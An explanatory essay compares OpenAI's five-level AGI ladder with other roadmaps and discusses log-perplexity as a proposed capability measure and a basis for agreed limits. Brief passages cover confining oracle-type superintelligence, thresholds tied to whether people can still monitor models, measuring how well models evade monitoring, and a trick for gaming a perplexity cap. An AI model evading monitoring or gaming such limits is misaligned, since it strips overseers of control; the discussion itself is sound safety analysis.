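Good had made a looser version of the argument six years earlier, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959). There, a machine only had to be "good enough" to work on designing a better one. Such a machine could be worse than people at law or conversation, so invention might come quite early. He expected an "explosion" to follow, in which people handed all scientific and technological problems to machines and no longer needed to work. That outcome covers most of what OpenAI later divided between innovators and organizations.

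Recent experience fits the 1959 version better. Agents already do much of the work in OpenAI's research organization, so AI is helping to design its successors even though it hasn't surpassed people at everything. Good was also right about the technology, since he thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry". But he didn't describe stages like chatbots, reasoners or agents on the way to it.

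### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book Superintelligence describes types of superintelligent AI that also look like a ladder at first. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command, then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, possibly in pursuit of very long-range goals. An oracle resembles a very able reasoner, a genie resembles an agent, and a sovereign has some of the independence of an organization.

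Bostrom didn't mean these types as stages. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarizes his view that each can more or less imitate the others, so they don't differ in what they can ultimately do. A genie becomes an oracle if its owner only asks it questions. An oracle can stand in for a genie by giving instructions for someone else to follow, or by writing a genie's program.

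For Bostrom, the important difference is how people might control each type. Builders can confine an oracle more easily than a genie, which has to affect the world to be useful. He counted this in favour of making the first superintelligence an oracle. That puts answering before acting, as the ladder does, but for safety rather than because acting is harder. He wasn't sure that oracles were safest overall, since an oracle could give enormous power to whoever owned it.

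Simple machines don't follow a sequence from oracle to sovereign either. One reader of the guide suggested that pocket calculators are oracles, satellite navigation systems are genies and self-driving cars are sovereigns, but a carmaker can build a self-driving car without first turning a calculator into a navigation system.

The guide also quotes an older argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. He thought a powerful question-answering system would need goals, because it would have to decide how to think and plan how to acquire knowledge. This would reverse part of OpenAI's order, since a reasoner would first need some of an agent's abilities.

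Language models weaken this argument for ordinary questions. Pretraining gives a model a great deal of knowledge that people have already gathered and written down, so the model can answer without planning how to find it. The argument is stronger for hard problems such as the unit distance conjecture, where the model had to choose which ideas to pursue and when to drop them.

### Who does the driving?

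Unlike OpenAI's levels, SAE International's levels of driving automation rank how a person and a car divide the single job of driving. At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it helps with both while the driver watches the road. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, but the driver must take over when alerted. At Level 4, the car no longer needs a driver as backup under its set conditions, and at Level 5 it can drive itself without those limits.

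SAE says its levels aren't ordered by sophistication or deployment. The machine acts at every level above 0, and the scale doesn't include invention because the job is always driving.

OpenAI's levels differ in the kind of work the machine does as well as in how much of it the machine does. A chemistry scale modelled on SAE's might run from software that looks up a compound to a system that plans and carries out a whole study alone, and people would know what they were handing over at each level. On OpenAI's ladder, people mostly hand over more of the work between reasoner and agent, but the work itself changes between agent and innovator. It seems unlikely that one principle could determine the order of both moves.

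Axios compared OpenAI's ladder to the levels of autonomous driving but didn't report that OpenAI had copied them. Researchers at Google DeepMind, however, acknowledged the levels' influence on their rival scheme. In the abstract of an early version, *Levels of AGI* (2023), they hoped their framework would be useful "in an analogous way to the levels of autonomous driving".

### Why DeepMind used more than one scale

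*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) separates three things that OpenAI's ladder combines. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks it can do that well. Autonomy is how much of the work people leave to it.

The performance scale starts with "Emerging" systems, which match or slightly beat an unskilled person. "Competent", "Expert" and "Exceptional" systems reach at least the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. Systems at each level can be narrow or general. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging and general because it did some tasks well but most less well. They rated AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as Superhuman but narrow.

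The levels of this scale are ordered by definition, since a system that beats 90 percent of skilled adults also beats half of them. The order does not imply that conversation comes before reasoning or reasoning before action. A general system can also be much better at some tasks than its overall rating suggests.

Morris and colleagues gave autonomy a separate scale from DeepMind's five performance levels. The autonomy scale runs from "No AI" through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Axios wrote that DeepMind's five levels made no reference to autonomy, which is true only of the performance levels.

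Morris and colleagues wrote that greater capability "unlocks" higher levels of autonomy, meaning that people could possibly, or would probably, succeed in using AI at those levels. They thought that AI could probably serve as a consultant once it was either an expert in one field or an Emerging general system, and that a full agent would probably need general performance at the Exceptional level or above. Designers and users would still choose how much autonomy to give the AI, taking the risks into account.

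People might choose less automation than the maximum available. Morris and colleagues pointed out that even if cars that can drive themselves anywhere become common, a learner will need to practise without the automation and an enthusiast may enjoy driving. Similarly, the owner of a chess program that no human can beat can still use it as a training partner.

The scheme avoids a single sequence because a system's place on one scale doesn't fix its place on the others. Leaving out "No AI", it has five levels of performance, two of generality and five of autonomy, which gives 50 combinations. Many are unlikely, because weak systems make poor agents, but an extremely capable system can have very little autonomy. OpenAI's ladder has no clear place for such a system. If a company had AI that could work alone for a week but only let it answer questions, one person might call it an agent and another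 a reasoner.

Morris and colleagues thought that the higher levels of autonomy might work well only if the AI knew when to ask for help and understood people's beliefs and feelings. They also warned that the order in which AI gains skills could affect safety. For example, a system that learned a lot of chemical engineering before it could reason well about ethics might be dangerous.

In DeepMind's framework, scientific discovery would come before full agency, the reverse of OpenAI's Levels 3 and 4. Morris and colleagues gave the use of AI to advance scientific discovery, such as work on protein folding, as an example of AI as an expert, one level below a full agent. They thought an Exceptional narrow system might be enough for this. The orders differ partly because the two companies define "agent" differently. OpenAI's agent works on a user's behalf and may ask for help, while DeepMind's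 is fully autonomous.

Events since 2023 support keeping autonomy separate from capability. Agents now do long tasks, but those in OpenAI's research organization still need a lot of steering. In DeepMind's terms, they are closer to "experts" under human guidance than to fully autonomous "agents". The same model can also be a chatbot in one product and an agent in another.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the earlier paper, has no stages. It divides intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic, including perception, memory and reasoning, and the other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones. Each system gets a profile showing the percentage of people it outperforms on each faculty. The comparison group is a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and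 they get the same tools as the AI. OpenAI's Level 2 uses a much narrower comparison, one person with a doctorate and no tools.

The ladder's levels are hard to find in such a profile. A chatbot's text and an agent's control of a computer both belong to one faculty, generation, while an agent's planning belongs to another, executive functions. Creativity isn't a separate faculty, because Burnell and colleagues doubt that anyone could isolate and measure it objectively. They accept that the faculties build on one another, but they don't say which an AI has to acquire first. The framework is still a proposal and needs better tests, especially of attention, learning and social cognition.

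### Building a body before a mind

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wanted to reverse the usual order of AI research. He argued in 1991 that the field had started at the top, with thought and reason, which people know about only through introspection. His group started instead with robots that could perceive and move. The researchers built each robot's control system in layers, and each layer had to work in the real world before they added the next. A basic layer might stop the robot from hitting things, and another might make it wander. One robot, Herbert, collected empty drink cans from offices.

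Brooks based his order partly on evolution. Life took billions of years to produce animals that could move, find food and avoid danger. Human language and reasoning followed in a tiny fraction of that time, so he inferred that they must be fairly simple to add once a creature can perceive and act. His approach used action as the foundation for reasoning and had no separate stage for invention.

Kirsh gave an early reply in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?* (1991), whose title refers to the distance between Brooks's insect-like robots and human intelligence. Kirsh agreed that a "startling amount of intelligent activity" needs no reasoning or thought. A creature can cope with fairly complicated surroundings if its perception picks out what matters for its task. But he thought there were limits to what a creature could do without concepts.

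Language models are strong evidence against Brooks's order as a rule for building AI. They write programs and prove theorems, although their developers never taught them to walk across a room. OpenAI also tried starting with action in its Universe project, and progressed much faster after it turned to text.

A weaker form of Brooks's evolutionary argument may still hold. A model can learn from text what happens when someone drops a glass or turns a key, but the people who wrote that text had bodies. Perception and movement may therefore have been necessary to produce the knowledge, even though each new AI system doesn't have to acquire them first. The success of language models also can't show that reasoning about text is enough to control a robot.

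### Moravec's four generations

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed a roadmap with a similar beginning and an ending much like OpenAI's. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, he forecast four generations of "universal robots", which he compared to animals. He measured their computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

| Generation | Comparable animal | Computing power, in MIPS | What the robots can do |
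|---|---|---|---|
| First, by about 2010 | Lizard | 5,000 | Simple chores, exactly as programmed |
| Second | Mouse | 100,000 | Learn from rewards and penalties |
| Third | Monkey | 5 million | Rehearse tasks in a simulation of the world |
| Fourth, by about 2040 | Human | 100 million | Reason abstractly and generalize |

He based the last figure on the eye. The human retina detects edges and movement in about a million small regions, roughly ten times a second in each. His own software needed at least 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take

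1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue. Multiplying by that ratio gives 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million.

Moravec put reasoning last even though computers were already fairly good at it. In *The Universal Robot*, he recalled that early reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. When researchers connected computers to cameras and robot arms in the early 1970s, the best control programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He attributed the difference to evolution, which over hundreds of millions of years had refined animals' ability to recognize things and find their way, while arithmetic had never mattered for survival.

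He expected developers to create the fourth generation by adding powerful reasoning programs to robots that could already perceive, act and learn. Reasoning came last because the robot needed something to reason about, not because it was the hardest part to build. He predicted that companies with no human employees or investors would follow, along with robot scientists that would make most of the discoveries known by 2050. His forecast therefore ends with invention and organizations, as OpenAI's ladder does, but he didn't make either a prerequisite for the other.

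Language models have supported Moravec's view of what is easy for computers, but their development has not followed his sequence. AI has proved new mathematical results without going through the lizard, mouse and monkey stages. Developers found a better source of general reasoning than the theorem provers and expert systems he had in mind. A single modern data-centre chip can do more than 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second, which is roughly his figure for the human brain, but the software that runs on it began with text rather than animal skills.

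His order could still be useful for robots. A machine that tidies an unfamiliar house needs reliable vision and movement, however good it is at mathematics. OpenAI's ladder avoids this problem because it leaves open whether an agent or an organization has to do physical work.

### Learning from experience first

The more recent *Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) also starts from an agent's experience, but does not follow the history of animals. It sets out a programme for the following five to ten years. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning.

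*The Alberta plan for AI research* centers on an agent that keeps learning from a stream of observations and rewards. According to the plan, the agent has to act to control what it observes, and it has to keep learning because the world is complicated and changes. To adapt quickly, it also has to plan, using a model of the world that it has learned for itself. Planning is a kind of reasoning, and here it improves an agent that can already act and learn.

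The plan has 12 steps. The first three concern learning from data and predicting it, and the agent starts choosing its actions in the fourth. Planning comes later, and the last step is to build an AI that makes another agent more capable. Neither conversation nor scientific discovery is a step.

In *The Alberta Plan for AI Research*, Sutton and his colleagues number their steps but don't treat the order as strict. They write that the word "roadmap" suggests a linear path, which is "not completely wrong" but leaves out part of how research works. The steps also depend on one another in ways that don't run from first to last, and researchers often work on them out of order.

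The Alberta Plan's biggest disagreement with OpenAI is about knowledge. Czech Technical University's announcement of a talk by Sutton, *Richard Sutton presents 49th Prague Computer Science Seminar*, says the plan "expends no effort trying to capture domain knowledge". Pretraining, by contrast, gives a model an enormous amount of human knowledge before it acts. Sutton avoids this because he thinks an agent should be able to cope with whatever it meets. *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’*, published by Amii, the Alberta institute behind the plan, says people can't pause the world whenever something new happens, so they learn as they go. Amii reports that Sutton also considers learning how to learn better a fundamental part of any general AI.

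Language models have become useful without first learning this way, so the Alberta Plan's order is not the only one that works. It also hasn't been the fastest route to conversation or mathematics. But Sutton and his colleagues allowed five to ten years for their approach, a period that ends between 2027 and 2032, so it is too early to judge whether it has failed.

Their criticism of systems that stop learning may also still apply. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, although the model can read notes and earlier messages. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) discusses a proposal by Dupoux and colleagues, who wrote that current systems "learn essentially nothing" once deployed. They propose AI that learns from both observation and action, and decides for itself when to use each.

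*The Evaluation Trap* agrees with much of this diagnosis but criticizes how the proposal would test its solution. If Dupoux and colleagues are right, continual learning, which OpenAI doesn't mention in its levels, could matter most at the top of the ladder, where an innovator or an organization has to keep working for months.

### The roadmaps side by side

| Roadmap | What it ranks | Are lower steps prerequisites? | Where action stands | Where invention stands |
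|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ladder (2024) | Kinds of ability, roughly in order of arrival | OpenAI hasn't said, though Altman said reasoners enable agents | Third of five levels | Fourth |
| Good (1965) | Machines before and after they surpass human intellect | Yes, by definition | No separate step | Follows from superior intellect |
| Bostrom (2014) | Nothing; he describes types of superintelligence | No, since each type can imitate the others | Genies and sovereigns act; oracles answer | No separate type |
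| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Stages of AI development, with dates | Largely, since the researcher is a coworker with a particular job | Second of three stages | Third, as AI research |
| SAE International (2021) | How a person and a car divide the driving | No | Every level above 0 | Absent |
| Morris and colleagues (2023) | Performance, generality and autonomy, separately | Capability unlocks autonomy but doesn't dictate it | Full agency is the highest level of autonomy | The example of discovery is one level below full agency |
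| Burnell and colleagues (2026) | Nothing in sequence; they profile ten faculties | Faculties build on one another in no fixed order | Spread over several faculties | No separate faculty |
| Brooks (1991) | Layers of a robot's behaviour | Yes | First, with perception | No separate layer |
| Moravec (1999) | Generations of robots | Yes, each builds on the one before | First | Last, after reasoning |
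| Sutton and colleagues (2022) | Steps in a research programme | Partly, but the steps also depend on one another in other ways | Fourth of 12 steps, before planning | No separate step |

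## Does OpenAI still measure progress by these levels?

OpenAI doesn't seem to have formally dropped the ladder, but its leaders now mostly describe progress in other ways. They have set target dates for automating the company's own research, and in November 2026 they proposed a single number, log-perplexity, that every AI developer could use to measure progress. Log-perplexity could also explain why abilities might arrive in order even if none depends on another.

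### The last level OpenAI claimed

The last clear claim that OpenAI had reached a level came in autumn 2024, when Altman said o1 was a reasoner. No similar public claim about Level 3, 4 or 5 has come to light, though one of OpenAI's leaders may have made one in passing in their many interviews. By June 2025, a company spokesperson was calling the levels an early attempt.

OpenAI could have claimed Levels 3 and 4 under the chart's wording. Its agents are "systems that can take actions" (Level 3), and its mathematical results of 2026 show "AI that can aid in invention" (Level 4). Both claims would have been open to dispute under the more demanding descriptions of those levels, and the company hasn't explained why it made neither.

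### From levels to dates

In his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that agents that could do real cognitive work had arrived in 2025, that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and that robots able to do tasks in the physical world might arrive in 2027.

The first two arrivals match Levels 3 and 4, in the same order, and the forecast for 2026 came true that May with the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The third arrival, robots, isn't on the ladder. Altman had also changed his mind about where physical work falls in the order, since his 2021 essay put assembly-line work before scientific discovery. The three-year sequence doesn't include organizations.

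In October 2025 he gave dates for two more of OpenAI's internal goals, an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028, and warned that the company might completely fail to meet them. The intern resembles an agent with one kind of job, and the researcher resembles an innovator, so these goals keep the ladder's order. But they cover only AI research, and they differ mainly in how much the system can do without a person. In that respect they are closer to the levels of automated driving than to the chart of July 2024.

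When the first date came, OpenAI announced that it had its research intern, though the system still needed a lot of steering. That left the company 18 months to build a system that could do a researcher's whole job. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay dated 6 September 2026, quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

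### The "AGI era"

OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra three days before that essay. Brockman called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". He thought people might look back on this period as when AGI was created, potentially with Astra, and added, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes these remarks and a similar one by NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and points out that neither man gave a definition, test or threshold. A level of the ladder could have served as one.

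In his interview with Stratechery, Brockman praised Alan Turing for replacing the undefined question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test, in which a person tries to tell a machine from a human by talking to it. Brockman agreed when the interviewer suggested that the meaning of AGI was still just as unsettled.

Astra's results don't settle the matter either. It scored 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard math problems, but 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench. It looks better at solving problems than at acting, as the ladder suggests, although nobody has matched the tests for difficulty. AGI Society also reports two scores on ARC-AGI-3, in which an agent explores unfamiliar environments and must work out the goals itself. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that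 preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. The same model could therefore pass or fail a demanding test for Level 3, depending on the software it runs with.

Brockman's claim is harder to accept under OpenAI's own charter, which requires AGI to be more autonomous than the company's research agents were in September 2026. The ladder can't settle the question because it never specified the point at which AGI is reached.

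### What log-perplexity measures

Pachocki proposed the new measure on 22 November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a program to predict a very large body of text. He therefore considers tracking how well models predict key to understanding the course of AI progress.

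The calculation takes a text the model hasn't seen and finds the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities:

log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*.

A lower number means better prediction. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model reads "I" and gives "really" a probability of 0.5, then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.25 (these figures are invented). The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.69 and 1.39, and their average is 0.92. Perplexity is *e*^0.92, or about 2.5, so the model was about as unsure, on average, as if it were choosing between two and a half equally likely tokens.

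Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a program can store a token in fewer bits if it assigned that token a high probability. Dividing log-perplexity by ln 2 gives the number of bits needed per token. At a log-perplexity of 0.91, a million tokens would take about 164 kilobytes, and at 0.76 about 137.

OpenAI measured its models' log-perplexity on a fixed set of data from its own codebase, which it had held out of their training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the mathematical breakthroughs began at about 0.76. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the published scores for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

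The slow period makes the ladder harder to explain with these scores. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. In those years OpenAI built its first reasoners and greatly improved its agents. He concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, which was just a larger model, the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3.

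### What the score misses

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, objects that log-perplexity describes the base model, before any reinforcement learning. The model has to predict each next token of a real text immediately, without writing down intermediate steps, so the score doesn't measure most of what a chain of thought adds. He also calls the score an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining.

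A Japanese summary of his article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), presents OpenAI's scores alongside AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses. A higher AECI score means a more capable model.

| Model | Log-perplexity, approximate | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same log-perplexity, but o1 is far more capable. GPT-4.5 had the lowest log-perplexity of the four OpenAI models but came third on the index. The same effect is smaller in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same log-perplexity but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning.

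Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to estimate how much progress the score leaves out. He took 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and used each model's log-perplexity and release date to predict its result on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. At a fixed log-perplexity, models still gained 6.9 points a year. The best models of this kind gained 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52 percent of the pace remained with log-perplexity held fixed (95 percent confidence interval, 35 to 75 percent). Ivanov says the figure may not apply to the leading companies' private models, but it is consistent with Mowshowitz's view that the measure misses "at least half the picture".

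The 2026 acceleration is puzzling in the opposite way, because log-perplexity has broken from its trend but broader capability indices haven't. In a research note of 5 December, METR suggested that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish report on the note, describes this as a hypothesis METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research. If the hypothesis is right, a model that predicts the next token well may still use a long chain of thought poorly.

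Scores also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens. Suppose two models predict a file equally well overall, with negative logarithms that add up to 100. The model that divides the file into 110 tokens scores 0.91, while the one that divides it into 100 longer tokens scores 1.00. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for such a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If so, GPT-4o predicted text better than its score suggests, and pretraining improved a little more in the flat years than it appears to have.

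The philosopher Toby Ord raised another doubt, that a test made of code could exaggerate the general improvement of recent models because they train on more code. Ivanov's results count against this, at least for the models he studied, since his estimate hardly changed when he measured prediction on web pages or other text instead. Ord also suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz thought this unlikely but possible, and noted that OpenAI had admitted its test set was small.

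### Limits instead of levels

OpenAI wanted a scale in 2024 to communicate its progress, but now wants one partly to restrain progress. On 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each threshold.

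Altman and Brockman backed perplexity as their "closest approximation of model IQ". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. But the two men didn't say where the threshold should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to companies that broke it. In a commentary with the same title as the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

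Suppose laboratories agreed to stop at a threshold of this kind, such as a log-perplexity of 0.70, until monitoring improved. Anyone with access to the model and an agreed test could check the number. OpenAI never offered such a check for the ladder's "human-level problem-solving" level. But a government couldn't tell from the log-perplexity whether the model could run a company or do a scientist's job. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, said nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which scores.

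Developers could also get round such a limit. Ivanov describes a model that never outputs the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, however capable it is. That trick would be obvious, but subtler ones might work. Kaplan objects that changes to the training data or the test format can move the score. A cap could also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. He wants several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

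Mowshowitz broadly supports the idea despite these problems. He calls the measure "highly useful", wants every leading lab to publish its scores, and thinks the scores don't have to be comparable between companies at first, because the path within one family of models is the most informative part. Anthropic published its own curve four days after he wrote this. According to oaoage, readers can compare only the slopes of the two companies' curves.

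### One quantity or a chain of prerequisites

Pachocki was arguing for a safety measure, but his idea can be adapted to explain the order of the ladder's levels. Perhaps each level needs a different amount of one underlying quantity, and no level is a prerequisite for the next.

Reasoners, agents and innovators might arrive in order because each becomes possible at a lower log-perplexity than the last, even if none depends on the one before. Metals heated in a furnace similarly melt in a fixed order, with tin melting at 232 °C, lead at 327 °C and aluminium at 660 °C, but lead would melt at the same temperature if there were no tin in the furnace. The Rasch model also works this way, with one figure for a system's ability and a fixed difficulty for each test.

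The explanation fails at the step from chatbot to reasoner if the quantity is log-perplexity. GPT-4o and o1 were at the same "temperature", but only o1 was a reasoner. The same is true of DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which share a base model. Raschka explains these steps better. In his view, pretraining gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the software around the model lets it apply that knowledge. These roughly match the chatbot, the reasoner and the agent, and the last two don't affect log-perplexity.

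The explanation fits the step to innovators better, since OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs came after log-perplexity had started falling quickly. But OpenAI was also improving its reinforcement learning and its agents in those months, and it is hard to tell from one developer's history which change was responsible. Ivanov's result also implies that any log-perplexity threshold would shift. If models become more capable at a fixed log-perplexity, a later model might make similar discoveries at 0.80.

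A broader single measure, such as an index of general capability based on many benchmarks, would register the arrival of reasoning models. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist finds that the best scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when those models appeared. OpenAI's log-perplexity barely moved in that period. But such an index is calculated partly from tests of reasoning and action, so it rises when a model becomes a reasoner and can't independently explain why the model became one.

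Observing new models won't show which explanation is right, because both predict that stronger systems will have the lower abilities as well as the higher ones. Their predictions differ about what would happen if developers changed a lower ability without changing the underlying quantity. Log-perplexity would be a suitable measure for such an experiment because it is taken before the training that turns a base model into a reasoner or an agent.

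Suppose a company took two copies of a base model with a score of 0.76 and trained both to solve research problems, but taught only one to use tools and carry out long tasks. If the ability to act is a prerequisite for innovation, the copy without it should fail to make discoveries, however well its base model predicts text. If only the underlying quantity matters, the two should do about equally well.

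The reverse experiment would start with a weaker base model, with a score of 0.91. Developers would train it to be an excellent agent, then see whether it made discoveries that a copy without that training couldn't. If it did, the ability to act would have made the difference, because both copies would have the same base model score. A failure would be less informative, since innovation might require both a capable agent and a better base model.
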